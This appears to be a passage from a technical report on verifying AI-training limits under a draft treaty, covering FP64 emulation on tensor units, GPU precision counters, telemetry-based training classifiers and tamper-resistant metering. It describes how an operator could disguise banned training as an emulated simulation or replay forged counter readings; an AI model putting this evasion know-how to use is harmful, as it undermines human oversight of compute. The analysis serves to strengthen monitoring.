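Uchino and colleagues also predict that their FP8 method could beat NVIDIA's 200 trillion on Rubin by a wide margin, but they had no Rubin chip to test it on. The measured FP8 speed on the GB300 is only a little over half its ceiling. If the method reached the same fraction of its ceiling on Rubin, its speed would be about 260 trillion.

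Świrydowicz and colleagues give a much higher theoretical limit for FP8 on the B300, 641 times the native FP64 speed. This appears to be a mistake. Their calculation allows one FP8 product per modulus, although the method needs three, and it uses an FP8 rate of 10,000 trillion operations per second, twice the figure in Uchino and colleagues' table. Correcting both lowers the limit to about 107 times the native speed, so the measured 67-fold gain is about 63% of the limit rather than 10%.

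### Measured accuracy

On ordinary inputs, emulation can be more accurate than native FP64. A native product rounds after each addition, while an Ozaki scheme can add whole numbers exactly and round only at the end. Hayashi and colleagues checked several methods against a 220-bit calculation, using an inner dimension of 8,192, and found that all the emulations had smaller errors than native FP64. With inputs of similar magnitude, the FP4 method was accurate to 58.2 bits. When the magnitudes ranged from 1 to about 2^32, its accuracy fell to 52.3 bits because the smaller numbers in each row lost some of their digits.

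Świrydowicz and colleagues designed a harsher test, in which they multiplied each column of A by a random power of two and divided the matching row of B by the same number, leaving the true product unchanged. Native FP64 gave the same answer every time. Ozaki-II with a fixed number of moduli lost accuracy even with modest scaling, and once the powers ranged from about 2^−34 to 2^34, the errors were large enough to change the overall size of the result. These matrices cause the same problem as the row (2^60, 1) and the column (2^−60, 1). The test used open-source software without cuBLAS's check on exponents, so it does not show that cuBLAS would fail.

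Extra products can fix the problem. Mazumder and colleagues calculate that an exact FP4 scheme needs 78 products instead of 59 if the numbers within each row and column differ by a factor of up to 2^16, and 134 if they differ by a factor of up to 2^64.

The FP8 and FP4 methods also depend on how precisely the tensor units add. They need exact sums up to 2^24, but Hopper chips keep only about 14 bits when adding FP8 products, a flaw that DeepSeek's engineers also had to work around in training. Mazumder and colleagues conclude that FP8 emulation could give wrong answers on Hopper and on Ada, NVIDIA's consumer chips of the same period. But Uchino and colleagues measured good accuracy with random matrices on an RTX 4090, which is an Ada chip, so the errors may appear only with less favourable inputs. NVIDIA does not document the precision of these sums for the B200 and B300. The ETH team confirmed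 the precision on a B200 by comparing results bit by bit with an exact calculation, but did not test a B300 this way.

Emulated results are easier to reproduce than native ones. Świrydowicz and colleagues multiplied the same matrices on the MI355X, B200 and GB300, and each Ozaki-II variant gave bit-identical results on all three. Native FP64 results differed slightly between chips, because rounding depends on the order in which the chip adds terms. An inspector who re-ran part of a declared simulation on different hardware could therefore require an exact match for emulated matrix products, but would have to allow small differences in native ones.

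## What emulation does to the signal

Emulation moves a simulation's matrix products from FP64 circuits to the units that AI developers use for training. The counters then record low-precision operations but don't show that the program combined them into results accurate to 16 digits.

### Counter readings by format

The table shows what to expect on the H100 and later NVIDIA chips, which report some types of tensor activity separately.

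| Matrix products | Reading that rises | AI work with the same reading |
|---|---|---|
| Native FP64 | FP64 tensor activity | Rare, mostly small scientific networks |
| FP64 emulated in INT8 | Integer tensor activity | INT8 inference |
| FP64 emulated in FP8 or FP4 | Pooled tensor activity, with no field of its own | FP8 or FP4 training and inference |
| FP32 emulated in BF16 | Half-precision tensor activity | BF16 training and inference |

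These patterns are inferences from the units each method uses. Published tests of emulation have measured speed, memory use and accuracy, but not these readings.

INT8 emulation is the easiest kind to recognise. Training in BF16 or FP8 should produce almost no integer tensor activity, so a job with a lot of it is probably either a simulation using emulation or a finished model running in INT8. FP8 and FP4 emulation are much harder to tell from training, and better counters would not help, because the tensor units multiply FP8 or FP4 matrices in both cases.

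Emulated FP32 could be just as confusing. An FP32 weather program normally makes little use of tensor units. If it uses BF16x9 for its matrix products, each FP32 operation becomes nine operations in BF16, the format most developers still use for training.

Rubin adds another uncertainty, since its TI16 format might raise the integer reading or a different one.

Emulation adds little to an inspector's difficulty on an A100. The chip has only the pooled tensor reading, so an inspector must already count each native FP64 tensor operation as 16 BF16 operations. The H100's separate FP64 reading removed the need to count FP64 work as BF16 work, but emulation brings that need back.

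### The upper-bound test

Suppose a simulation needs 10^23 FP64 operations in GEMMs. The draft treaty counts each FP64 operation as four FP16 operations, so running the simulation in native FP64 counts as 4 × 10^23. That is below 10^24, the level at which the treaty bans all training, so the inspector can rule out a banned run. If the program instead emulates FP64 with 15 INT8 products, the chips perform 1.5 × 10^24 low-precision operations, which is above that level, and the inspector can no longer rule out a banned run.

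Other methods inflate the count even more:

| Emulation method | Products | Operations recorded for 10^23 in FP64 | FP64 operations at which the job reaches 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| INT8, Ozaki-II | 15 | 1.5 × 10^24 | 6.7 × 10^22 |
| INT8, Ozaki-I with 7 slices | 28 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^22 |
| FP8, Ozaki-II | 37 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^22 |
| FP4, Ozaki-II | 59 | 5.9 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^22 |

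A simulation of 10^23 operations is very large. Perlmutter could do only about 2.4 × 10^22 FP64 operations in a 48-hour job, even at the peak rate of its tensor units. But the same problem affects much smaller jobs at the treaty's approval threshold of 10^22. At the INT8 emulation speed that AMD's engineers measured for large matrices, 100 B200s would complete 10^21 FP64 operations in about 21 hours. That job would count as 4 × 10^21 operations if run natively, which is below the threshold, but as at least 1.5 × 10^22 if emulated, which is above it.

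An inspector who knew that a job was emulated could divide its operation count by the number of products, but that number varies. NVIDIA's *CUBLAS Library*, the manual for cuBLAS, gives the number of INT8 slices as the number of bits plus one, divided by eight and rounded up. A user who sets 39 bits gets 5 slices, or 15 products in the faster version of Ozaki-I. The automatic setting uses at least 53 bits, or 7 slices and 28 products. It can go up to 79 bits, or 10 slices and 55 products, before it switches to native FP64. So a change in the input data alone could nearly double the number of operations recorded for the same simulation.

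The inspector could also leave INT8 operations out of the total, on the grounds that hardly anyone trains in INT8. But a B200 or an MI355X runs INT8 as fast as FP8, so a developer using either chip could switch to INT8 to escape the count. On a B300, INT8 is too slow to be attractive for either training or emulation. Simulation programmers would use FP8 or FP4 instead, and the inspector cannot leave those out.

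### Why emulation does not hide training

Emulation adds low-precision operations to a simulation, but it does not remove any from a training run. Sending a training run's own matrix products through an FP64 emulator would raise its count of these operations by a factor of 15 or more. A job whose complete total is below the limit is therefore too small to be a prohibited run, whether or not it used emulation.

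Heavy use of native FP64 remains good evidence against training, but fewer simulations will show it, so the inspector will have to check more jobs in some other way. Emulation also gives a dishonest developer a plausible excuse, because a flagged job will often really be an emulated simulation. An inspector who accepted that explanation without checking would miss training runs that the counters had correctly flagged.

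### Time spent in GEMMs

The number of extra false alarms depends on how much simulation work emulation can take over. In November 2026, Świrydowicz and colleagues set out AMD's position that fewer than 10% of scientific computing workloads suit emulation. They profiled 47 configurations of eleven applications and benchmarks on AMD chips and found that ten of the eleven had no dominant FP64 matrix product. Kampman reported that AMD, while promoting the MI430X that month, repeated the 10% figure and a claim that emulation triples memory use.

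One in eleven is about 9% of the programs, not of the computing time. The list includes HPL and a test of memory bandwidth, neither of which is a scientific application. It leaves out electronic-structure programs such as VASP, Quantum Espresso and BerkeleyGW, which are among the heaviest users of GEMMs. VASP alone accounted for at least a fifth of the GPU jobs submitted to Perlmutter in March 2025.

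An older and broader survey supports AMD's general point. Domke, Vatai and colleagues (2020), in *Matrix Engines for High Performance Computing*, timed 77 benchmarks on an Intel server. Only ten used GEMMs or other dense linear algebra routines:

| Benchmark | Field | Share of running time in GEMMs |
|---|---|---|
| HPL | Dense equations | 77% |
| Laghos | Fluid dynamics | 41% |
| MILC (two versions) | Lattice quantum chromodynamics | 40% and 36% |
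| NTChem | Quantum chemistry | 26% |
| botsspar | Linear algebra | 19% |
| bt331 | Fluid dynamics | 14% |
| socorro | Materials science | 10% |
| Nekbone | Engineering | 5% |
| mVMC | Physics | None, but 14% in related library routines |

The average over all 77 was 3.5%, or about 2.5% without HPL. These averages overstate what emulation could replace, because some of the matrices are tiny, such as those in lattice quantum chromodynamics, which are mostly 3 × 3. On a B200, INT8 emulation with 16 moduli was slightly slower than native FP64 at 2,048 rows and faster by 4,096. The threshold is much lower on a GB300, where FP8 emulation matched native FP64 at 512 rows, so how many matrix products are worth emulating depends partly on the chip.

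Both studies include Laghos, but their results for it seem to conflict. Domke and colleagues described it as the only program in its group that was not highly optimised, which may explain why their version spent so much time in GEMMs.

Averages over benchmarks also don't account for how often people run each program. Domke and colleagues examined a year of records from Japan's K computer, covering 487,563 runs. Programs that probably contained GEMM functions took up 53.4% of the machine's time, but the records did not include the time spent inside those functions. Combining the machine's use by field with their benchmark timings, they estimated that infinitely fast matrix hardware would have saved 7.1% of the machine's time, the share spent on GEMMs and related routines.

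That estimate is probably too low. Materials science accounted for 45% of the K computer's use, and the three programs that represented it spent no time in GEMMs. If they had spent the same share of their time in GEMMs as the quantum chemistry program, the total would have been about 19%. AMD's 10% is therefore reasonable for a broad mix of codes, but the figure could be much higher at a centre with many chemists and materials scientists.

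Emulation can change a job's precision mix a great deal even when GEMMs are a small share of the work. Suppose a simulation does 10^22 FP64 operations, a tenth of them in GEMMs. If emulation replaces each FP64 GEMM with 15 INT8 products, the counters would record 1.5 × 10^22 INT8 operations and 9 × 10^21 FP64 operations. Low-precision operations would then make up 62.5% of the total, although 90% of the original work still runs in native FP64.

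The amount of extra memory that emulation needs depends on the software. Świrydowicz and colleagues found the roughly threefold increase with an open-source program and matrices of 40,960 rows. The manual for NVIDIA's cuBLAS library gives a limit of 8 gigabytes of extra working space for FP64 emulation, which would add only about a fifth to the memory needed to multiply matrices of that size natively. Emulation with cuBLAS can therefore still use more memory, but not necessarily three times as much.

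On chips with little native FP64, some programs that used to be limited by memory become limited by the FP64 units instead. In the AMD paper, Świrydowicz and colleagues project that this would happen to about 50 of their 131 plotted routines on Rubin, and to about 100 on AMD's own MI455X. If emulation cannot take over these routines, they will keep the FP64 units very busy, which will make it easier for inspectors to recognise the jobs as simulations.

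### Emulating memory-bound code

Matsuoka argues that emulation can take over many of those routines. He co-wrote the 2020 survey, so he knows how little time most simulations spend in GEMMs. He proposes rewriting other calculations, such as stencils, as small matrix products and emulating those in FP8.

Emulation multiplies the amount of data, which could badly slow a program already limited by memory bandwidth. Matsuoka avoids this with a fused program that reads each FP64 number once, splits it, multiplies the pieces and reassembles the result without sending the pieces back to main memory, so memory traffic stays about the same. On a B300, native FP64 holds the 7-point stencil to about a third of the 4 trillion operations per second that memory could support. In Matsuoka's model, fused emulation removes that limit.

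Engineers at NVIDIA found that an earlier version of the model didn't fully account for the time the chip's ordinary integer units need to convert every input into remainders before the tensor units can start. A large GEMM uses each input thousands of times, so the conversion time hardly matters. A sparse matrix-vector product uses each matrix entry once, so the conversion can take longer than everything else. In the September 2026 revision, Matsuoka accepts this and returns such products to native FP64 at the current estimated conversion time. Matsuoka also concedes that emulated three-dimensional Fourier transforms would take 4.9 to 6.7 times as long as memory alone would require, although they would still be faster than the B300's native FP64.

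All of this comes from a model, and Matsuoka leaves the measurements to a later paper. Until they appear, there is little reason to assume that most memory-bound simulations will move to the tensor units.

If he is right, though, emulation would severely affect the upper-bound test. At 37 FP8 products each, 4 trillion FP64 operations per second become 148 trillion FP8 operations per second. That is only 3% of a B300's FP8 peak, but 1,000 chips would record about 9 × 10^22 operations in a week. This is nine times the draft treaty's approval threshold, and programs of this type now hardly use tensor units.

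### NVIDIA's position and default settings

NVIDIA's claims fall between AMD's and Matsuoka's. The company promotes emulation for moderate and large matrix products and leaves small ones in native FP64. In NVIDIA's test on an RTX PRO 6000, emulation made the materials-science program Quantum Espresso run 1.5 times as fast overall. With the precision reduced to 39 bits, the speedup was nearly threefold and the results still agreed to 12 digits. NVIDIA expects similar gains for many programs of the same type.

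Quantum Espresso's threefold speedup also suggests that GEMMs took at least two-thirds of the original running time, because a smaller share would have limited the speedup to less than threefold even if emulation had made them instantaneous. That share is far above the benchmark average, partly because native FP64 is so slow on this GPU.

NVIDIA does not seem to expect emulation to handle everything. According to Peddie, the company is aiming Rubin HPC, which has faster access to scattered data, at simulation in climate science, engineering, genomics and finance.

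Whether emulation changes the counter readings also depends on the default settings. In *Precision Redefined*, a June 2025 talk, Bayraktar described NVIDIA's plan for cuBLAS. Users would at first have to opt in to emulation, and "after enough exposure" NVIDIA would switch to opt-out, with emulation running unless a user turned it off. The cuBLAS 13.3 manual, from May 2026, still describes environment variables for enabling emulation and notes that default values may change.

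Bayraktar explained that opting in to emulation also affects other libraries that call cuBLAS, so one setting can change the readings of a program whose author never thought about emulation. If NVIDIA completes the switch to opt-out, a routine software update could change readings across a whole machine. FP64 tensor activity would fall and integer or pooled tensor activity would rise, even though the scientists were running the same simulations as before.

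NVIDIA's *GEMM-based Emulation in cuEST* describes the company's quantum chemistry library, which by default uses emulation and mixed precision wherever they should be faster, though users can choose native FP64 instead. The library's performance table lists 67 trillion FP64 matrix operations per second for an H200, the same as the chip's native rate, but 150 trillion for a B200, whose native rate is 40 trillion. This suggests that the same chemistry job, with the same settings, would show FP64 tensor activity on an H200 and integer tensor activity on a B200.

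### Traces of an emulated job

An emulated simulation still differs from a training run in several ways, but researchers have not tested whether an inspector could reliably detect the differences.

| Trace | Measured | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting and reassembly | The time they add at different matrix sizes | How they would appear in routine readings |
| Remaining FP64 work | Most tested programs do FP64 work outside GEMMs | That enough of it remains visible in an emulated job |
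| No optimizer update | Nothing for emulated jobs | That its absence could identify a simulation |

Splitting the inputs and reassembling the results should show up as integer work on the ordinary units and as pauses in tensor activity. On a B200, INT8 emulation with 16 moduli reached about 3% of the chip's INT8 peak for matrices of 1,024 rows and 47% for 16,384 rows. Much of the shortfall came from time spent preparing inputs, assembling results, moving data and starting each step.

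This trace is weakest for the jobs that matter most, because large matrices produce the largest counts and the extra work shrinks relative to the multiplications as matrices grow. Better software reduces the extra work further, as *EmuGEMM* does by combining the steps. FP8 and FP4 training also has to scale and convert numbers before multiplying them, so an inspector would need to distinguish that preparation from the preparation for emulation.

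The FP64 work that remains is a more promising signal. In the earlier example with a tenth of its work in GEMMs, 37.5% of the recorded operations were still in FP64, and an ordinary training run of a large language model has no reason to do that much work in FP64. cuBLAS also adds some FP64 tensor activity when it falls back to native FP64 matrix products. It can fall back because of the data, the matrix size or a shortage of memory, so the amount may vary between runs of the same program.

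But programmers are starting to remove this trace too. cuEST now runs some irregular non-GEMM calculations on pairs of FP32 numbers instead of FP64. A job dominated by large GEMMs may also do very little other work, and so leave little of this trace.

The missing optimizer update is the least useful of these differences. Adam's update is such a small part of training that an inspector could not easily tell from the precision mix whether it was absent, and inference has no optimizer update either.

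An inspector could get a clearer answer, without anyone reading the code, by asking the operator to rerun a sample of the job with emulation turned off. In cuBLAS, this means setting one environment variable to zero. A real simulation's matrix products should move to the FP64 units, while a BF16 training run should look the same as before, because it has no FP64 products to emulate. On a GB300, where native products can be 67 times slower than emulated ones, ten seconds of matrix multiplication might take 11 minutes. The check would fail for a program with its own emulation code, which would ignore the cuBLAS setting.

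## Other signals, disguise and the trustworthiness of readings

Once simulations emulate FP64, an inspector can't tell from precision counters alone whether many jobs are training or physics. Other measurements, such as how much power a GPU draws or how its memory use changes over time, don't depend on number formats. Researchers have classified jobs from these signals with high accuracy, though mostly on programs unlike those run at a scientific computing centre.

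### Classifying jobs without precision

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that NVIDIA GPUs have provided for years: how busy the chip and its memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and data traffic to and from the host. They recorded these once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of the runs, 867 were AI training, 352 were inference and 185 were something else.

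They cut the recordings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 statistics for each, such as the average power and the strength of any repeating pattern. A random forest, which takes a vote among decision trees (here 400), then classified each window as training or not. It was right 98.2% of the time, recognising 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagging 3.06% of the others.

The method also worked well on new hardware, where fixed thresholds for pipe activity do poorly. After training on eight of the GPU models, the classifier was more than 99% accurate on the ninth, although it had probably been trained on many of the same programs running on the other chips. When it was trained on a single consumer GPU, its accuracy on data-centre chips often fell below 50%.

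Patterns over time seem to matter a great deal. Rahman and Tajdari also measured arithmetic intensity, the ratio of operations to bytes moved, for 286 deliberately awkward cases on an H100, nearly all of them inference. In 101 of them, the ratio fell within the range for training. Like its precision mix, a job's average arithmetic intensity is therefore a poor way to tell inference from training.

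Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200, instead of using the chip's own readings, and sampled it about 10 million times a second. Their 930 five-second recordings of undisguised jobs covered 25 non-AI workloads and 17 language models, with 4 to 21 billion parameters, doing inference and three kinds of training. A classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy when tested on language models left out of its training data. Guessing "training" every time would have scored 55%. Accuracy was still about 95% at 38,000 samples a second, so a much slower probe might be good enough.

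The optimizer update was the most recognisable part of training, though it is usually too small to show in the precision mix. The arithmetic units do little while it runs, so the chip's power briefly dips.

A single power meter for a whole building might also detect training. In a large training run, thousands of GPUs alternate in step between computing and exchanging gradients, so the site's power rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that follows this rhythm even as its speed changes. In tests on simulated power data, the detector caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, and needed a meter that takes at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. The team built the simulation's model of inference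 themselves and have not compared it with real measurements.

### Few scientific programs in the tests

Only 65 of Rahman and Tajdari's 1,404 runs, under 5%, were scientific computing, including fast Fourier transforms and n-body simulation, which calculates the forces between many particles. Gargiulo and Kulp's non-AI workloads included no complete scientific program, only an idle GPU and small routines running in a loop, such as sorting a list or multiplying a sparse matrix by a vector.

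Neither paper mentions emulated FP64. The closest workloads are Gargiulo and Kulp's plain INT8 and BF16 matrix products, but a simulation using emulated FP64 also does other work that would change its power draw. Their 97% result is therefore weak evidence of how the classifier would label such a simulation.

The programs at a real centre are also much larger and more varied than the test programs. Neither paper lists VASP among its test programs, though VASP accounts for more of Perlmutter's GPU jobs than any other program.

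The 3.06% false-positive rate has a similar limitation because it combines inference with all other non-training work. Inference runs outnumbered the rest by almost two to one, so the rate for physics programs alone could be much higher or lower. Ansari wrote in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) that no published study gave false-positive rates for detecting training from power use. The newer experiments provide some of these rates, but not for full scientific codes.

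The building-wide meter may mistake some simulations for AI training, because many simulations also repeat a cycle of computing one time step and then exchanging data between processors. Kimpson and colleagues warn that non-AI programs with a training-like cycle would set off their detector. A large simulation whose steps take about a second is a likely example.

### What precision adds

Precision counters could resolve some of these cases. A job that has a once-a-second rhythm but does most of its arithmetic in native FP64 is very unlikely to be training a large model, and the power reading alone would not show this.

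Rahman and Tajdari expect that measuring tensor activity would improve detection, but they did not test by how much. In their appendix, they write that tensor-core use helped separate AI from other work. This appears to be a slip, since none of their nine readings measures it.

The counters also measure how much arithmetic a job did. A power signal can suggest that a site is training a model, but Kimpson and colleagues note that total energy use gives only a loose upper bound on computation if the operator is uncooperative. Testing an upper bound still requires operation counts, or at least the number of chips and how long they ran.

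A monitoring tool called KempnerPulse already combines precision with other readings. As the Kempner Institute's *Workload Classification & Health States* explains, it gives each GPU one of 12 labels by going through a list of rules and stopping at the first match. These are the three that matter here, in order:

| Label | Tensor activity | FP64 activity | Multiprocessors active |
|---|---|---|---|
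| Tensor-heavy compute | at least 50% | any | at least 60% |
| Tensor compute | at least 15% | any | at least 40% |
| FP64 / HPC compute | any | at least 20% | at least 50% |

Because the tool checks tensor activity first, it would label a simulation with 50% FP64 activity and 20% tensor activity as "tensor compute", even if the tensor work was also in FP64. The fixed 20% threshold also means the tool could not label the 7-point stencil as FP64 on a B200, though it could on a B300. The tool is meant to help people use their GPUs well, so a wrong label does little harm.

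### False alarms at a large centre

Cankur and colleagues counted 75,703 jobs on Perlmutter in a month. If none of them were training and a classifier wrongly flagged 3.06%, the inspector would have about 2,300 false alarms to investigate.

That calculation treats the published rate as a rate per job, but it is a rate per 30-second window. A 55-minute job contains 110 windows. If the inspector flagged a job whenever one window looked like training, and errors were independent across windows, about 97% of innocent jobs would be flagged. Requiring most of a job's windows to look like training would almost eliminate these false flags. But the errors are probably not independent, because a program that resembles training in one window is likely to resemble it in the next. If the classifier misjudged some programs throughout and others never, the rate per job would be close to 3% under either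 rule.

A size filter reduces the problem without any better classifier. A single-node job on Perlmutter cannot reach 10^22 operations, the draft treaty's approval threshold, within the 48-hour limit. Excluding those jobs leaves 11,520:

| Jobs the classifier has to check | Number per month | False alarms at 3.06% |
|---|---|---|
| All jobs | 75,703 | 2,300 |
| Jobs on more than one node | 11,520 | 350 |
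| The same, without jobs that used only FP64 units | about 6,400 | 200 |

The last row shows what precision could contribute, assuming that FP64-only jobs are as common among the larger jobs as among all jobs (44%) and that the classifier's errors are spread evenly. Cankur and colleagues tested neither assumption.

The inspector can set the size limit much higher than one node. On A100s, 10^22 operations take about 8,900 GPU-hours at full BF16 speed, so a job needs at least 47 nodes to finish them in 48 hours, or 24 if the inspector allows for INT8. If 500 jobs a month were that large, a 3.06% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 15 of them, which a small team could investigate. To catch a run split into many jobs, the inspector would also have to apply the 8,900 GPU-hour limit to each user's or project's total.

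Even then, most flags would be wrong if large training runs are rare. In Rahman and Tajdari's tests, 97.4% of the windows the classifier flagged were training, but well over half of the runs they tested were training runs. If one of the 11,520 larger jobs were a training run, the inspector would get about 350 false alarms and one correct flag. A flag at a scientific centre is therefore very weak evidence of a violation, though it is a reason to look more closely.

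### The cost of disguise

Deliberate disguise makes AI training harder to detect and slows it down. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier averaged only 43% to 87% on the hardest kinds of disguise when it had not seen them before, and the disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested slowed training by 28% to 69%.

Those slowdowns mean that training takes about 1.4 to 3.3 times as long. Using native FP64 to keep a training run out of the low-precision counts would usually slow it far more. At peak rates, the slowdown is the chip's BF16 rate divided by its FP64 rate. The table shows how long 1,000 chips would need for 10^24 operations, the level at which the draft treaty bans all training.

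| Chip | Slowdown in FP64 | Time in BF16 | Time in FP64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 16 | 37 days | 1.6 years |
| H100 | 15 | 12 days | 173 days |
| B200 | 63 | 5 days | 289 days |
| B300 | 1,900 | 5 days | 24 years |

Real runs would take longer in either format because chips rarely sustain their peak rates. A developer who would otherwise train in FP8 would lose twice as much on all of these chips except the A100, which has no FP8 mode.

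A developer with enough money could make up for the slowdown from training in FP64 on H100s by using 15 times as many chips. That would be expensive and conspicuous, but a government might consider it. On B300s it is not feasible. AMD's MI430X is the exception among new chips, since 1,000 of them could do 10^24 FP64 operations in about 40 days at the projected rate.

Where emulation is common, a developer can avoid these costs by training in low precision and calling the job an emulated simulation.

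### Protecting the counters

All of this assumes the readings are genuine, but an operator who controls the host computer can forge them. For example, the operator could run a permitted simulation once, save its readings, and send them again while the chips did something else. Improving the classifier would not help, because its input would be a real record of a simulation.

How serious this is depends on whom the inspector has to trust. A cloud company that wants to check its customers can usually rely on its own readings, because a customer who rents a virtual machine does not control the system underneath. A treaty inspector would be checking the owner of the machine. Rahman and Tajdari list three protections that their method would need in that case:

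- The monitoring program must read the values through a path that the operator cannot alter.
- The hardware must sign the readings with its own key, and each request must include a fresh random number so that the operator cannot replay old answers.
- The chip or host must verify the monitoring software when it starts, so that the operator cannot substitute a version that never reports training.

Precision counters would need the same protections, and the signed record would have to keep a separate total for each number format.

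Some of the necessary hardware exists. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of NVIDIA's confidential computing, describes how a GPU creates a signing key from a secret built into the chip and measurements of its firmware. The GPU uses this key to sign an attestation report, which lets someone elsewhere confirm that the GPU is genuine and identify its firmware and driver. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the same kind of protection for multi-GPU systems, including encrypted links between the GPUs. This removes a limitation that Ansari still listed in April 2026.

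Attestation covers the software loaded at launch, so it could help show that an approved monitoring program had started, but it does not record the arithmetic that followed. Confidential computing also disables the H100's performance counters, so NVIDIA would have to change that mode to provide signed counts of operations.

Ansari compares several ways to build a protected meter. Adapting the existing counters would be cheapest, but he considers it the weakest option against a determined operator, because NVIDIA designed the counters for debugging and they are accessible through firmware interfaces. A stronger design puts a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure to monitor all instructions and data passing to and from the AI chip. Nobody has built a working prototype of such a meter, and its effect on speed is unknown. Ansari cites one estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development,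 then another 4 years before enough chips have the meter. Chip designers could change the available number formats several times during those five and a half to eight years.

Ansari suggests using adapted counters within a country, where providers are likely to cooperate, and enclosed processors for international agreements. He also argues that the hardware must reliably reveal tampering, as seals and cameras do in nuclear inspections, but need not make it impossible. This standard seems sensible for precision readings, since a broken seal would give the inspector a reason to treat the job as unknown.

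Monfared and colleagues are more sceptical of protected hardware, pointing out that researchers have repeatedly broken such protections on processors and demonstrated cheap attacks on NVIDIA's version. They propose sending the GPU a calculation with random inputs, such as a large matrix multiplication, and timing the answer. A late answer suggests that other work is occupying the chip. This test needs no trusted counter, but it would not show whether the other work was training or an FP64 simulation that also used the tensor units.

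### Probes outside the operator's control

An inspector's own probe doesn't rely on the operator's software, but someone still has to install and guard it. Gargiulo and Kulp expect their method to require physical access to the hardware, protection against tampering with the probe, and probably continuous on-site monitoring. Their probe covers one GPU, so monitoring every GPU in a machine the size of Perlmutter would take 7,168 probes. Sampling a few GPUs would take fewer, but the operator might learn which ones are monitored and run only innocuous jobs on them. The meter that Kimpson and colleagues propose would need far fewer installations, but its signal would be weaker and would mix many jobs together.

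Neither device reads number formats, so they cannot replace precision counters. They could help to check whether the operator's other readings are honest. Rahman and Tajdari tried a simple version of this on a desktop computer with an RTX 5080, comparing the power that the GPU reported with the power that a smart plug measured at the wall. For 13 undisguised workloads, the relationship was

wall power ≈ 0.97 × reported GPU power + 76 watts,

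with a typical error of 38 watts. An operator who reported an idle GPU while it was drawing several hundred watts would stand out clearly.

False precision readings would be harder to catch this way. An operator could report the true power draw but claim that the tensor units were nearly idle, and this would be plausible because high power with little arithmetic is normal for scientific programs that move a lot of data. Cankur and colleagues classified 81% of Perlmutter's jobs as memory-bound, and these tended to use more energy than compute-bound jobs with the same number of GPU-hours.
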